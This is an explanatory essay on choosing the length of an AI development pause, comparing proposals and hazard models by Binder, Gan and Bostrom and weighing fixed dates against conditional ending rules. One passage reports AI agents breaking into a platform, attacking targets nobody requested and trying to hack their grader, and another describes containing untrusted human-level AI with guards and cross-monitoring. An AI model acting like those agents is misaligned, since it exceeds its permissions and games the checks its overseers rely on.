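# Choosing the Length of an AI Development Pause Adaptively

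## What a pause at human-level AI is, and how long it is proposed to last

A pause on AI development is a period in which nobody develops AI more capable than a set level, though existing AI may stay in use. In a slowdown, which many of its supporters call pacing, development continues at a deliberately reduced speed. Researchers, campaigners and company executives have proposed both, for periods ranging from two weeks to several decades.

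Several proposals would pause AI development at or near human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that writes detailed AI scenarios, calls this top-expert-dominating AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) describes it as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, and treats it as a future development. The stage after that is superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A pause at human level would give people time to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it.

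### What stops and what goes on

Companies make more capable models chiefly by training them, which means running an enormous computation over data on many thousands of specialised chips and then refining the result. A pause rules out training runs that would take capability past the agreed level. Proposals differ on whether it also rules out research. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lifland would pause AI research and development as a whole. One reason to pause research too is that better algorithms let the same chips produce a stronger model.

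During a pause, people could keep using the AI they already have, which would be a significant resource at human level. The most detailed picture of such a pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario whose recommended course is called Plan A. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, outlines the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In his outline, the agreement lets companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling AI up to a capability ceiling, and their models soon become able to take most white-collar jobs.

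Computing power is harder to hold constant. Factories keep making chips and the chips keep improving, so the stock of hardware grows during a pause unless the agreement limits that too. A developer who resumes after five years would then have far more hardware than before, and might make the next advances faster than if there had been no pause. Plan A includes a safeguard against this, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each side builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement broke down.

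Safety research also continues, and giving it time is the main reason to pause. Much of it is on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish may find them hanging up on customers with difficult problems, because the pay scheme rewards something other than what the manager wanted. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, describes agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

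### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Whether more time makes people safer depends on where the danger comes from, and a few terms help to keep this straight.

Hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a particular month if none has happened before. If the hazard stays at *h* per month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so even a small hazard adds up over time. For illustration, a hazard of 1 per cent per month gives a chance of about 11 per cent over one year and 45 per cent over five.

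State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. A family living on a flood plain faces this kind of risk, because the river could flood in any year they stay. Step risk is danger that comes from moving to a more capable system, however long the move takes. In surgery, for example, working at half speed does not remove the danger to the patient, though a better-prepared surgeon would help.

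A pause at human level prolongs the state risk in the hope of reducing the step risk. Astral Codex Ten lists several dangers that grow with waiting. The agreement may collapse. A country may have hidden some of its chips (the AI Futures Project guesses about 1.5 per cent) and may use them to build dangerous AI in secret. The project thinks this would take a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve every year, so a small laboratory could eventually train what once needed a data centre the size of a city. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also strike during the pause, when more advanced AI might have helped to prevent it.

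The step risk is that the next system turns out to be misaligned and too capable for anyone to stop. A pause reduces this risk only if people learn something during it. Otherwise, the next system is just as dangerous when the pause ends, and everyone has been exposed to the state risk in the meantime without benefit.

### Why stop near human level

One argument for a late halt is that researchers can learn little about strong AI systems from weak ones. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense for this reason. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei is arguing for a slowdown, not a halt, but the same reasoning applies to when to halt,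 because researchers can learn more from systems that are closer to the dangerous kind.

Plan A's reasons have more to do with what human-level AI could contribute. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, huge numbers of AI systems as good as the best human researchers would work on alignment during the pause. Nobody would need to trust them fully at first. Guards and inspectors would keep them inside secured data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and humans would investigate anything suspicious. Alexander expects these measures, if applied carefully enough, to contain AI at the level of top human experts but to fail against superintelligence. Human level would therefore be roughly the highest level at which people could still get useful work from AI they don't trust.

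I find nothing in this reasoning that makes the height of the stopping point safe in itself.

The safeguards would have to work at dozens of companies for years, against systems as clever as the people guarding them. AI also passes human experts in some fields well before others, so somebody has to judge when it has reached human level on "virtually all" tasks. If they judge too late, the halt will come too late. These are reasons to stop earlier, and Lifland, whose group wrote Plan A, wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

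### The proposed lengths

The best-known early proposal was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in March 2023. Its signers called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no such pause took place.

Amodei proposes slowdowns. The September essay states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei hopes that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and that alignment research in that time could greatly reduce the risk. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if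 it ever came to believe otherwise.

The follow-up also outlines a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In the passage Lifland quotes, a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Development would continue with older models in the meantime, and Lifland estimates that the rule would delay human-level AI by only a few months.

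Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the pause for itself, as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sane thing to do is stop the car.

Plan A combines a slowdown with a pause. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They place almost all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and AI research becomes public. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and in about 2035 they stop at the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first-named author, told Axios'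 *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The pause at human level ends when people are very confident that they have solved alignment. In the scenario this happens in 2040, after five years, but the five years are not a deadline. Astral Codex Ten describes a longer period of about ten years of work at that level. It adds that once trustworthy AI guards against war and broken agreements, the world could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if it took that long to be certain. A pause can safely last longer when there is less state risk.

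Plan S, one of the alternatives the AI Futures Project discusses, starts with a halt. Lifland's preferred version of Plan S would stop capability growth for at least three to five years and then let it resume very slowly. Lifland prefers Plan A overall, though, for fear that the Plan S agreement would not last.

Other proposals have no end date. PauseAI wants a halt until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, hopes for a global pause lasting decades, or one that people could strengthen until it lasted indefinitely. If there is no global pause, Alexander's fallback is for the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for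 as long as their lead over the next competitor allows, perhaps two months or six.

| Proposal | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | At least six months | Pause; never took place |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days after training each frontier model | Slowdown |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first, for each much stronger model | Slowdown |
| Alexander's fallback | As long as the leaders' head start, perhaps two or six months | Pause by some companies |
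| Amodei's hope for pacing | An extra year or two | Slowdown |
| Plan S, in Lifland's preferred version | At least three to five years | Pause, then slowdown |
| Plan A | About 2035 to 2040 in the scenario | Slowdown, then pause |
| PauseAI's proposal | No end date | Pause |

The figures in the table measure different things. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would recur with each much stronger model, while the "year or two" is the total delay he hopes pacing as a whole will bring.

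### The situation in December 2026

No states have agreed to pause or slow AI development. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, including Amodei, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not call for one yet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI backed the idea as a company, in a statement that *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter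 Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces. Amodei's essays followed in September and November. The closest thing to progress between governments is a White House step towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote.

Amodei thinks that a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. They disagree partly about how fast alignment research will go. Nobody can know that in advance, or how well societies will cope with human-level AI, how long rival countries will keep to an agreement, and how long voters and leaders will want the pause to continue. A pause would produce evidence on all of these, so the people in charge of it would need to decide what to watch and whether each finding should lengthen or shorten the pause.

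## What another month of pausing buys and costs

Another month of pausing is worthwhile if the safety research done in that month reduces the danger of later development enough to outweigh the downsides of waiting. During that month, people remain exposed to the risks of existing AI, and the benefits of the next AI are delayed. Depending on what the downsides include, the same test can lead to anything from no pause to one lasting several decades.

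### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a simple version of the test in 2021. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as a trade-off between state risk and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. State risk is the background chance of extinction that humanity faces each year until the launch. In this version, the launch either kills everyone or goes well and ends the danger for good. The aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival.

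The chance of a good outcome is the probability of surviving until the launch multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well. Waiting another year lowers the first probability by the background hazard and raises the second by whatever research achieves. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in the second is larger than the background hazard, and the time to launch is when the two are equal. If a launch today has an 80 per cent chance of going well and a year of research would raise that to 82 per cent, the proportional gain is 2.5 per cent, so the year is worth waiting unless the background hazard is higher than that.

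If the launch risk falls at a steady rate *r* and the background hazard is *d*, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk reaches *d*/(*d* + *r*). Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth every year. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile for 29 years, until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. If the hazard is 2.5 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile for only five months, until the launch risk is about 19 per cent.

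### Gan's hazard equation

The danger of waiting in Binder's model does not depend on how capable existing AI is, and safety research does nothing to reduce it. In a pause at human-level AI, much of the danger would come from the AI itself, and research would make that AI safer along with its successors. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts both points into one equation. The model covers the stretch from the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for AI that fully automates software engineering, to top-expert-dominating AI. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the hazard at any moment is

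hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the leading AI, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI.
- h(F) is the state hazard: the monthly danger of operating AI of capability F, before any safety knowledge.
- k(F) is the step hazard: the danger of each unit of capability gained, also before any safety knowledge. Speed is the capability gained per month, so k(F) × speed is the step hazard per month.
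- S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the share of the danger that remains once people have it. When S is 0, all of the danger remains, and every further 0.69 of S halves it.

A pause sets the speed to zero, which removes the step hazard during the pause and leaves only the state hazard, h(F) × e^(−S). Halving the speed halves the monthly step hazard but doubles the number of months, so the total step hazard stays the same while the total state hazard doubles. In both cases, the extra time reduces the hazard only by increasing S.

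The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazards in each month, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.386, that probability is 75 per cent.

The value of a month follows from this. Write *w* for the hazard of standing still and *A* for all the hazard that still lies ahead once development resumes. A month's pause adds about *w*. It also adds an amount of knowledge *m*, the safety yield, which takes roughly that fraction off everything ahead, so it saves about *m* × *A*. Gan values the month at *m* × *A* − *w*. If delay has a further cost *c* per month, the pause should go on while

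*m* × *A* > *w* + *c*

### A 12-month pause in numbers

In Gan's example, a 12-month pause comes at the very start of the period, and computing power also stops growing during the pause. Development then follows the path it would have taken anyway, a year later.

At full speed, the stretch lasts 18 months and has a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The yield is 0.0861 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Twelve months of research leave 36 per cent of the 1.386, or 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model's state hazard is low, at 0.00235 a month. The total is 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent.

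Most of the gain comes early. The first month removes about 0.114 of hazard and adds about 0.002, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. The second month removes 8.3 per cent less than the first, since there is less danger left to remove. But it also adds 8.3 per cent less, because the knowledge from the first month has made the existing AI safer. The twelfth month still removes about 50 times what it adds. Gan stops at a year, but the same arithmetic carries on:

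| Length of pause | Later hazard | Hazard while waiting | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 0 | 75% |
| 12 months | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.176 | 0.024 | 18% |
| 36 months | 0.062 | 0.026 | 8% |
| 60 months | 0.008 | 0.027 | 3% |

The last column never turns upward, however long the pause.

Gan proves a general form of this in an appendix. For a pause that starts at a given moment and has a constant yield, no intermediate length is strictly better than both not pausing and pausing for as long as the deadline allows. If knowledge keeps its full value, the benefit and the cost of another month shrink by the same factor, so whichever is larger at first stays larger. If some knowledge goes stale as AI advances, the case for a long pause is stronger, because the cost of another month shrinks faster than the benefit. This happens because all of the new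 knowledge protects the people who are waiting, but only part of it protects later development.

If the inputs stay constant, weighing research against exposure can show whether to start a pause, but it can't show when to end the pause unless something else changes.

The yield may fall as researchers use up the easier problems. In this example, it would have to fall from 8.3 per cent a month to about 0.17 per cent before another month did more harm than good. Losses from delay would end the pause sooner, because safety knowledge does not reduce them, while the benefit of each extra month keeps falling until it no longer exceeds them. The risk that the agreement collapses has much the same effect. In Gan's own scenario, the pause ends because of a rival, which the AI Futures Project estimates would need about a year to catch up.

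Hardware growth during the pause complicates this because it lets developers pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would then lower the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if the research achieved nothing. This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If a fast restart is more dangerous than that, as people who worry about a stockpile of unused chips believe, the pause could raise the risk instead.

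### Stopping at the top instead

Gan's pause comes when AI has just learned to automate software engineering, while the proposals to pause at human level would stop at the other end of the scale. By the end of the full-speed path, the hazard has reached 1.20 a month. Half of that is state hazard, which continues after development stops, so a freeze at that point would carry a more than 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in its first month.

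At a yield of 0.0861, research could outweigh an exposure of 0.60 a month only if the cumulative hazard ahead were about 7, which would make catastrophe practically certain without the pause. But Gan's main scenario includes no danger beyond this point, because it assumes that top-expert-dominating AI still under control can help align its successors. In that scenario, a pause at the very top has no benefit. Anyone who proposes one must think the step to superintelligence is itself dangerous.

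The value of another month of pausing falls steadily over the 18 months. It turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if the developer moves its idle research computers to safety work.

These figures are a strong argument against racing to human level and then stopping, but a weaker one against Plan A. The 0.60 remains after a developer has spent 18 months at full speed with 5 per cent of its computing power on safety. Under Plan A, developers would reach the same capability after years of slower, closely inspected work. They would have a larger S, and guarded data centres might also lower h(F). These preparations could let the pause pass a test it would otherwise fail.

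Researchers might also learn more from stronger AI, which is a reason to start the pause later. Gan tests this by assuming that the research yield triples over the period. With that change alone, it is still best to start at the beginning. If half of early knowledge is also out of date by the end, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then helps only a little, increasing the risk reduction from 45 to 48 percentage points.

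### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 40 per cent are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The 40 per cent is for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that such a system would amount to a 12-month pause at the start, then works out the yield that makes the risk come to 40 per cent. The example translates a belief about the effect of a year's pause into a belief about monthly research progress, which is easier to check once a pause is under way. Because the calculation takes the 40 per cent as given, it is not evidence that a year's pause would bring the risk to that level.

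Gan cites some much lower estimates of the danger. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk is 5 per cent, the first month of the pause removes about 0.004 of hazard instead of 0.114. The hazard from exposure during the pause shrinks in proportion, so research still removes 50 times as much hazard as exposure adds. But a loss from delay that was negligible beside 0.114 can easily be larger than 0.004, so people with low estimates of the danger need to estimate that loss more carefully.

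Gan measures one effect of pausing, the value of the services that customers lose. Under one policy, a developer spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then resumes development with a larger share of its computers on safety than before. Its customers lose about half the value of its services over the first two years, but only 4.1 per cent over five years. Gan reports these losses alongside the risk, without converting one into the other.

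### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths against a longer pause. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and ageing. He compares the decision to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient could die while waiting.

Bostrom calculates his numbers from a person-affecting standpoint, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not those of people who may be born later. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone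 is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, that chance must be below 33 per cent.

The more useful version lets people wait while research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk of launching now, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ today's death rate (1 in 40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The wait that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

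*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk removed by research each year | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
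| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits appear only where the risk is high and research is fairly slow. The wait is shorter when research is fast, because the risk soon falls, and when research is very slow, because waiting gains too little. The top row shows how much the result depends on the standpoint. Even with an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone and no prospect of improvement, the best course from this standpoint is to launch immediately, because a one-in-five chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more than 40 years for certain.

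For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's answer is a pause of eight months. Binder's test gave 29 years with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, and five months with a hazard of 2.5 per cent, which is Bostrom's death rate. The two models are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference between months and decades comes from whether the hazard of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out or the chance that a given person dies.

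Bostrom's death rate of about 0.002 a month can also serve as the delay cost missing from Gan's example. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the yield stays at 8.3 per cent, the pause should end after about 47 months when the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, 29 months when it is 25 per cent, and nine months when it is 5 per cent. None of these pauses is indefinite, but they all assume Gan's yield, which is about ten times the rate in the 10 per cent row of Bostrom's table.

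### Discounting, quality of life and mortality

Many people value benefits less the further away they are. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, and the best wait gets longer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk stays at 50 per cent without safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching.

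A better life after the launch makes it worth launching sooner. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Once the difference in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person does not want to wait for the better life. But above some level of risk, waiting is better however good life would be afterwards. With a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by a tenth a year, that level is about 34 per cent. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many, which lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years.

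The best length also depends on the death rate during the wait. In one scenario, where the technology is ready now and the risk is 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles, and rises to 18 if medicine has already brought the death rate down to the level expected after a launch. Adding a discount rate of 1.5 per cent to that last case raises it to almost 34 years. A pause at human-level AI that produced good treatments for ageing would thus remove much of Bostrom's reason for ending it. Bostrom doubts this would happen quickly, because clinical trials take years, and thinks death rates are more likely to rise around that time than to fall.

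### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research need not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he leaves loosely defined), and safety researchers have to work with weaker systems. In Phase 2, AGI exists, but its developers delay its launch. They can test it and use its abilities in their research, so progress is rapid at first.

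In the scenario already mentioned, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, then 25 per cent a year for one year, 5 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more. Each of these pauses ends when the yield from research falls, which never happens in Gan's constant-yield example, so the yield is the first thing to watch during a real pause.

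Research in early Phase 2 is so productive that it can be worth hurrying to get there and then pausing, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would take five years by default, with the risk at 20 per cent today and falling by 5 per cent a year until then. If people could also choose the speed of development, the best course in his model would be to build AGI as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

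The advice to hurry to a finished system depends on that system being fairly safe to keep. Bostrom's most dangerous Phase 2 doubles the ordinary death rate, which adds about 0.002 a month. Gan's state hazard at the top of the full-speed path is 0.60 a month, nearly 300 times as much. If the true figure is anywhere near Gan's, hurrying to finish the system is a bad idea.

Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and learn about the risk by testing it. At first they consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk at the time. A system with an 80 per cent risk therefore fails four times out of five, but one test does little to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

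Even tests this crude improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In one of them, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. The gain comes from launching early when tests go well and late when they go badly, which no fixed date allows. Bostrom points out that the gain also depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

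### The people Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the far future matters, so the new paper surprised many of his readers. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. Bostrom says he is setting them aside for later work, but Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

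Readers made similar objections in comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit added that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end.

Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the standpoint all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out because it deserves weight alongside others, as one party in a "moral parliament". On children, he answered that people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in future ages. His critic accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from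 being indifferent to human extinction.

The critic's distinction has a large effect on the length of a pause. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to about seven years if the survival of future generations counts for as much as the post-launch lives of everyone now alive. That is a modest weight by the standards of Bostrom's earlier writing, and a greater weight brings the best wait close to Binder's 29 years.

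Another objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the other 3 per cent living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second outcome monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should like the first even less, since it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. The more elaborate models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. In the version where extra years are worth less to people who already have many, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch comes when the risk is still 21 per cent, which corresponds to killing about one person in five.

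Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent marks the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, not a level of acceptable risk. The simple model behind it ignores a great deal, including how the gains and losses are distributed. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still leads to very unequal outcomes.

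These replies are a fair defence of the paper, but they also limit its use. If the difference between killing people and letting them die matters, or if it matters how deaths are distributed, then life expectancy alone can't determine how long a pause should last. A government that has halted development and must actively decide to let it resume may also find it hard to maintain the distinction between killing and letting die.

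Häggström would also require informed consent, just as heart patients decide for themselves whether to have the operation. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the odds can inform the choice regardless of who should make it.

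## Fixed dates, conditions and risk limits: the forms an ending rule can take

An ending rule states when and how a pause stops. The simplest is a calendar date. If governments agree to a two-year pause, everyone knows from the start how long it will last, and inspectors only have to check that no one trains a more capable model before the date. But governments can't know in advance how dangerous the next system will be when the pause ends.

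Another option is to set no end date and pause until people meet some condition. PauseAI wants to wait until people know how to build more powerful systems safely. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, describes a more modest version, in which the pause ends once a regulator for AI is operating. Anyone can check whether a regulator exists, but whether people know how to build a safe superintelligence is much harder to tell. If whoever judges this gets it right, the condition determines how safe the next step will be but not how long the pause lasts, which might be one year or fifty.

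A rule can also set a minimum length, to guard against a hasty verdict, and a condition for ending the pause after that. Amodei's waiting period is similar. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. The forum user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that companies test a new model for at least 10 days before using it internally. The minimum might rise to 90 days because more capable models have faults that short tests tend to miss, such as those involving memory, long tasks or swarms of AI systems working together.

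A renewable term ends on a set date unless the parties extend it. For example, they might pause for six months at a time and vote before each term runs out. The parties know how often they have to decide, but the total length depends on whether they keep agreeing. If they can't agree, the pause ends, whereas if the pause lasted until a condition was met, disagreement would prolong it.

A hazard limit caps the monthly chance of catastrophe without setting a length for the pause. Assessors estimate that chance, and developers may advance only as fast as they can without exceeding the limit. If even slow progress would exceed it, they have to stop until safety research has lowered the hazard. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) similarly describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower when progress would overwhelm institutions.

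| Ending rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to chance | What people must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Length | Danger of the next system | Whether anyone trains a stronger model early |
| Condition with no date | Safety at the end, if the judges are right | Length | Whether developers have met the condition |
| Minimum length, then a condition | Shortest possible length | Any time beyond the minimum | The date, then the condition |
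| Renewable term | Dates of the decisions | Whether the parties agree to extend | The vote, and the evidence behind it |
| Limit on hazard | Highest monthly danger | Speed and length | The hazard itself |

### What can go wrong with a date

Whoever sets the date has to guess how fast safety research will go. If they set it too early, the pause ends while the next system is still dangerous. If they set it too late, people bear the state risk for longer than necessary. For example, if governments agree on five years and researchers solve alignment in two, the other three years would prolong the danger from existing AI and delay new medical treatments without making the next system much safer.

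Developers may also prepare to speed up when the pause ends. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. The hardware built up during the pause would also turn gradual progress into one jump, with less chance to find and fix problems along the way. Companies that know the end date can plan for the jump by buying chips and designing a model they can start training the day the pause ends.

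Gan's scenario illustrates how large the jump could be. In it, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a developer stopped capability research for the first 12 months while its computing power kept growing, then resumed with the same share of that power as before, it would then get from the Automated Coder to human-level AI in about 11 months instead of 18. The year-long pause would therefore delay human-level AI by only about five months.

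Chips accumulate under the other ending rules too, but a company can't schedule a sprint for a day it doesn't know.

A fixed date also weakens the incentive to make progress on safety. A company that is allowed to resume in January regardless of what happens has no commercial reason to spend the pause on alignment research. If it must convince assessors first, it has a reason to fund the research and publish the results, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

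Legislators set deadlines for government agencies because deadlines can spur people on, but US federal agencies missed over half of those that Congress set them between 1995 and 2014. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) notes that scholars and policymakers have looked for ways to enforce such deadlines more vigorously, including "hammer provisions", which impose a consequence if the agency is late. In a pause, the obvious consequence of unfinished safety work would be to continue the pause, which would make the date a minimum length with a condition attached.

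### The case for a date

The main advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to judge the science to decide when the pause ends. A company also can't end the pause early by training a model to do well on a safety test.

The science is also not ready for this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that they would end up approving companies that continue dangerously, and perhaps favouring some companies over others.

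Rivals are also more likely to believe a date. Westover points out that a company shows it is serious by stopping now, whereas a promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to trust. Similarly, if the United States said it would pause until alignment was solved, China might suspect that it would declare alignment solved as soon as that was convenient. An agreed date would leave the United States less room to do this.

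The end date can also depend on how far behind a rival is. Astral Codex Ten suggests half-jokingly that if China is two years behind, a Western pause should last 1.9999 years. This "surgical pause" would use nearly all of the lead for safety while keeping the West slightly ahead. But it requires knowing how large the lead is and when AI is about to become dangerous, so its supporters advise being very conservative about both.

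A condition might also never be met to everyone's satisfaction. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and that the pausing countries would argue over it. Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended, as some moratoria meant to be temporary have. In an essay on the debate, Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thought a world that never got AI had a more than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. Alexander therefore preferred short, carefully designed pauses.

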